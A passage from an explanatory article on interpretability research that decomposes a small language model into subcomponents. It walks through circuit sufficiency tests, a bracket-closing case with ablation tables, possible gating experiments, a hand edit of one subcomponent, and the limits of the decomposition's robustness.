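| Others removed by random amounts | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Others removed as harmfully as possible | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

A small circuit can be sufficient because the search has removed its competition. Imagine a core circuit that adds 3 to the score of "her". Elsewhere in the model, subcomponent A adds 5 to the score of "his" and subcomponent B subtracts 5 from it:

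| Subcomponents present | Score of "her" | Score of "his" |
|---|---|---|
| Core, A and B | 3 | 0 |
| Core only | 3 | 0 |
| Core and A | 3 | 5 |

The core is sufficient alone, and removing A and B together changes nothing, so a search for the smallest sufficient circuit leaves both out. But in the full model, A is present, so the right answer also depends on B. "Her" became more likely than in the full model, which suggests that something like this happened, because a faithful copy of the computation should be about as uncertain as the original.

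So a small sufficient circuit shows that a few parts can produce an answer, but this is weak evidence that the model's own computation is confined to them. Bushnaq and colleagues expect many published circuits to have the same problem, because researchers rarely test a circuit against the most harmful combinations of the omitted parts.

Failure under adversarial ablation is not conclusive either, because a small circuit can fail even when none of the leftover subcomponents has a real function. Suppose a hundred leftover subcomponents each change the score of "his" by 0.1, half of them upwards and half downwards. Together their effects cancel, but an optimiser that removes only the downward half raises the score by 5, and the circuit fails. Bushnaq and colleagues recognise this danger, so on single prompts they let the optimiser control only subcomponents that VPD had already marked as important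 there, and removed the others by random amounts. This reduces the problem, but some of the 150 may still be in the circuit only to help it withstand artificial combinations of removals.

Removing parts from the intact model gives evidence that doesn't depend on either search. When the researchers removed the layer 3 attention subcomponent at the end of the first path, the top prediction changed from "her" to "his". The model therefore relies on that path, but the experiment doesn't show how much else it relies on.

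The matching prompt "The prince lost" produced a robust set of 160 subcomponents, including 95 of the 150 at the same positions. Six were again enough. When the researchers ran the princess prompt with those six, the model answered "his", which suggests that it defaults to "his" and outputs "her" only when given a specific signal.

### Closing an angle bracket

Mathematicians write the inner product of two vectors as "< u , v >". Given "< u , v", the model assigns ">" a probability of 0.547. A robust set for this prediction has 158 subcomponents. Fourteen are enough if everything else is absent, but they fail under adversarial ablation.

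The two subcomponents with the largest direct contributions to ">" are in the MLPs of layers 2 and 3. Bushnaq and colleagues removed each of them from the full model, and then both. Their results are the probabilities in this table. The log-odds are a further calculation that they did not make:

| Removed | Probability of ">" | Log-odds | Drop in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.547 | 0.19 | |
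| Layer 3 subcomponent | 0.158 | −1.67 | 1.86 |
| Layer 2 subcomponent | 0.243 | −1.14 | 1.32 |
| Both | 0.046 | −3.03 | 3.22 |

The log-odds of a probability $p$ are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. They suit this comparison because they equal the token's score minus a term that depends only on the other tokens' scores. If two subcomponents each add a fixed amount to the score of ">" and don't change any other score, removing both lowers the log-odds by exactly the sum of the separate drops. Drops in probability don't add in this way, and here the separate drops of 0.389 and 0.304 total more than the original probability of 0.547.

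In log-odds, the separate drops add up to about 3.2, almost exactly the joint drop, as expected if the two subcomponents act in parallel. If the layer 2 subcomponent had acted only through the layer 3 one, removing both would have done no more damage than removing the layer 3 one alone.

However, the graph of connections also links the two in series. The layer 2 subcomponent contributes directly to ">", but it also strongly influences two layer 3 subcomponents that feed the one in the table. This series link may matter little for the final score, since the graph estimates connections from gradients, which can misjudge the effect of a removal. Alternatively, two effects may cancel. If 0.5 of the layer 2 subcomponent's 1.32 passes through the layer 3 one, removing both should lower the log-odds by only 1.86 + 0.82 = 2.68. A backup that compensates for one removal but not for both could make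 up the difference. One prompt isn't enough to distinguish these explanations or to rule out that the near-perfect addition is a coincidence.

Without the two subcomponents, the model shifted probability to other closing symbols such as ")". It evidently still represented that a bracket was open, but not which kind. "Closing a bracket" therefore involves at least two functions, which need not be in the same place.

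The MLPs at "v" can learn about the opening bracket only through attention. To find out which attention layers matter, the researchers removed the attention output subcomponents at this position, one layer at a time:

| Attention removed at "v" | Probability of ">" |
|---|---|
| None | 0.547 |
| Layer 1 | 0.015 |
| Layer 2 | 0.02 |
| Layer 3, except for one subcomponent | 0.498 |

The result therefore depends heavily on attention in layers 1 and 2 and very little on most of what attention writes in layer 3. The exception is a layer 3 subcomponent that seems to set the general size of the activations. Removing it essentially destroys the prediction, but this is probably not evidence about how the model handles brackets.

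The damage in layer 2 looks specific. The probability of ")" rose from 0.079 to 0.279 and that of "]" from 0.015 to 0.075, so the model still predicted a bracket but no longer distinguished between the types. The damage in layer 1 looks more general, because the most likely token became the end-of-document marker, with a probability of only 0.056. Layer 1 may well carry information that many later computations depend on.

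The graph suggests that these two attention layers also work partly in series. Layer 1 brings information about the opening bracket to "v", partly because the model routinely attends to recent tokens. This information then helps activate a query for opening brackets in layer 2. But both layers also read the position of "<" directly. Removing the two together would help show how much of their contribution is shared, but the researchers don't report that experiment.

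### From dependence to gating

These removals show that the prediction depends on attention, but only a double difference could show gating. The bracket prompt is promising for this test because the model does not predict ">" after "< u ,", although the bracket is still open. Perhaps the current token determines whether information about the bracket has any effect. An experimenter could run all four combinations of an attention write, carrying either "<" or no bracket, and the remaining state from either "v" or the comma. If "<" increases the layer 2 subcomponent's activation much more with the state from "v" than with the state from the comma, attention and the current token interact.

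The measurement has to come after the MLP's nonlinearity, so it should use subcomponents of the second MLP matrix, which read the activated neurons. The experimenter also has to control for the output of layer 1 attention, since it stays in the residual stream and carries information about the bracket too.

Bushnaq and colleagues made a first attempt to find where such interactions could occur. For pairs of subcomponents in the first MLP matrix, they measured whether both write strongly to the same neurons and are active at the same tokens. In layer 0, most pairs had little overlap. The exceptions were mainly pairs within one group of related subcomponents, and a few subcomponents that overlapped with almost all the others. This is encouraging for studying gates one at a time, but overlap only makes an interaction possible. Layer 1 had many more overlaps, which they see as a possible sign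 that VPD decomposed it badly.

### Editing one subcomponent

Because a subcomponent has one read direction and one write direction, it is easy to edit by hand. Bushnaq and colleagues found six subcomponents in the layer 2 MLP that are active on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but not on ordinary colons. They replaced the write direction of one of these subcomponents with the direction for the letter "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces.

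The researchers compared this with fine-tuning a small set of added weights in the same matrix. Fine-tuning on 947 examples worked better and had fewer side effects on other text. With ten examples, it had fewer side effects on nearby tokens but more on text in general. They chose the task because so few subcomponents seemed to be involved, and they describe it as cherry-picked.

The edit shows that the subcomponent's read direction picks out emoticons well, but it is much weaker evidence that emoticon prediction is located in that subcomponent. This is because the other five subcomponents remained in place, and a strong enough write can override them, as ROME's edits may override facts stored in other layers.

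### Size, robustness and missing links

In a model with only four layers, each layer has to serve many purposes. In a larger model, a function might have its own layer or be spread across more layers.

The decomposition also breaks down under longer attacks. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how far the predictions moved from the original ones as the optimiser took more steps, using a measure that is zero when the two agree:

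| Optimisation steps | Divergence from the original predictions |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents therefore matter a lot. The researchers don't aim for complete robustness, because a thorough enough optimiser can always exploit small, meaningless contributions. They think much more robustness is achievable, but they can't yet say how much is enough. The search for the 150 subcomponents used only four optimisation steps at a time, so a longer attack might reduce the 0.443 further.

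Mechanisms that VPD has divided among matrices still need to be reassembled. The researchers group subcomponents that tend to be important at the same token position. One group contains attention subcomponents for opening angle brackets from both layer 1 and layer 2, the kind of link between layers that APD was meant to find. But two subcomponents can be important at the same tokens without working together.

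The grouping also ignores links between positions, and attention consists of such links. In the bracket example, some subcomponents read "<" at the first position, and others use the result three positions later to predict ">". These subcomponents may all belong to one mechanism, but the grouping cannot detect that.
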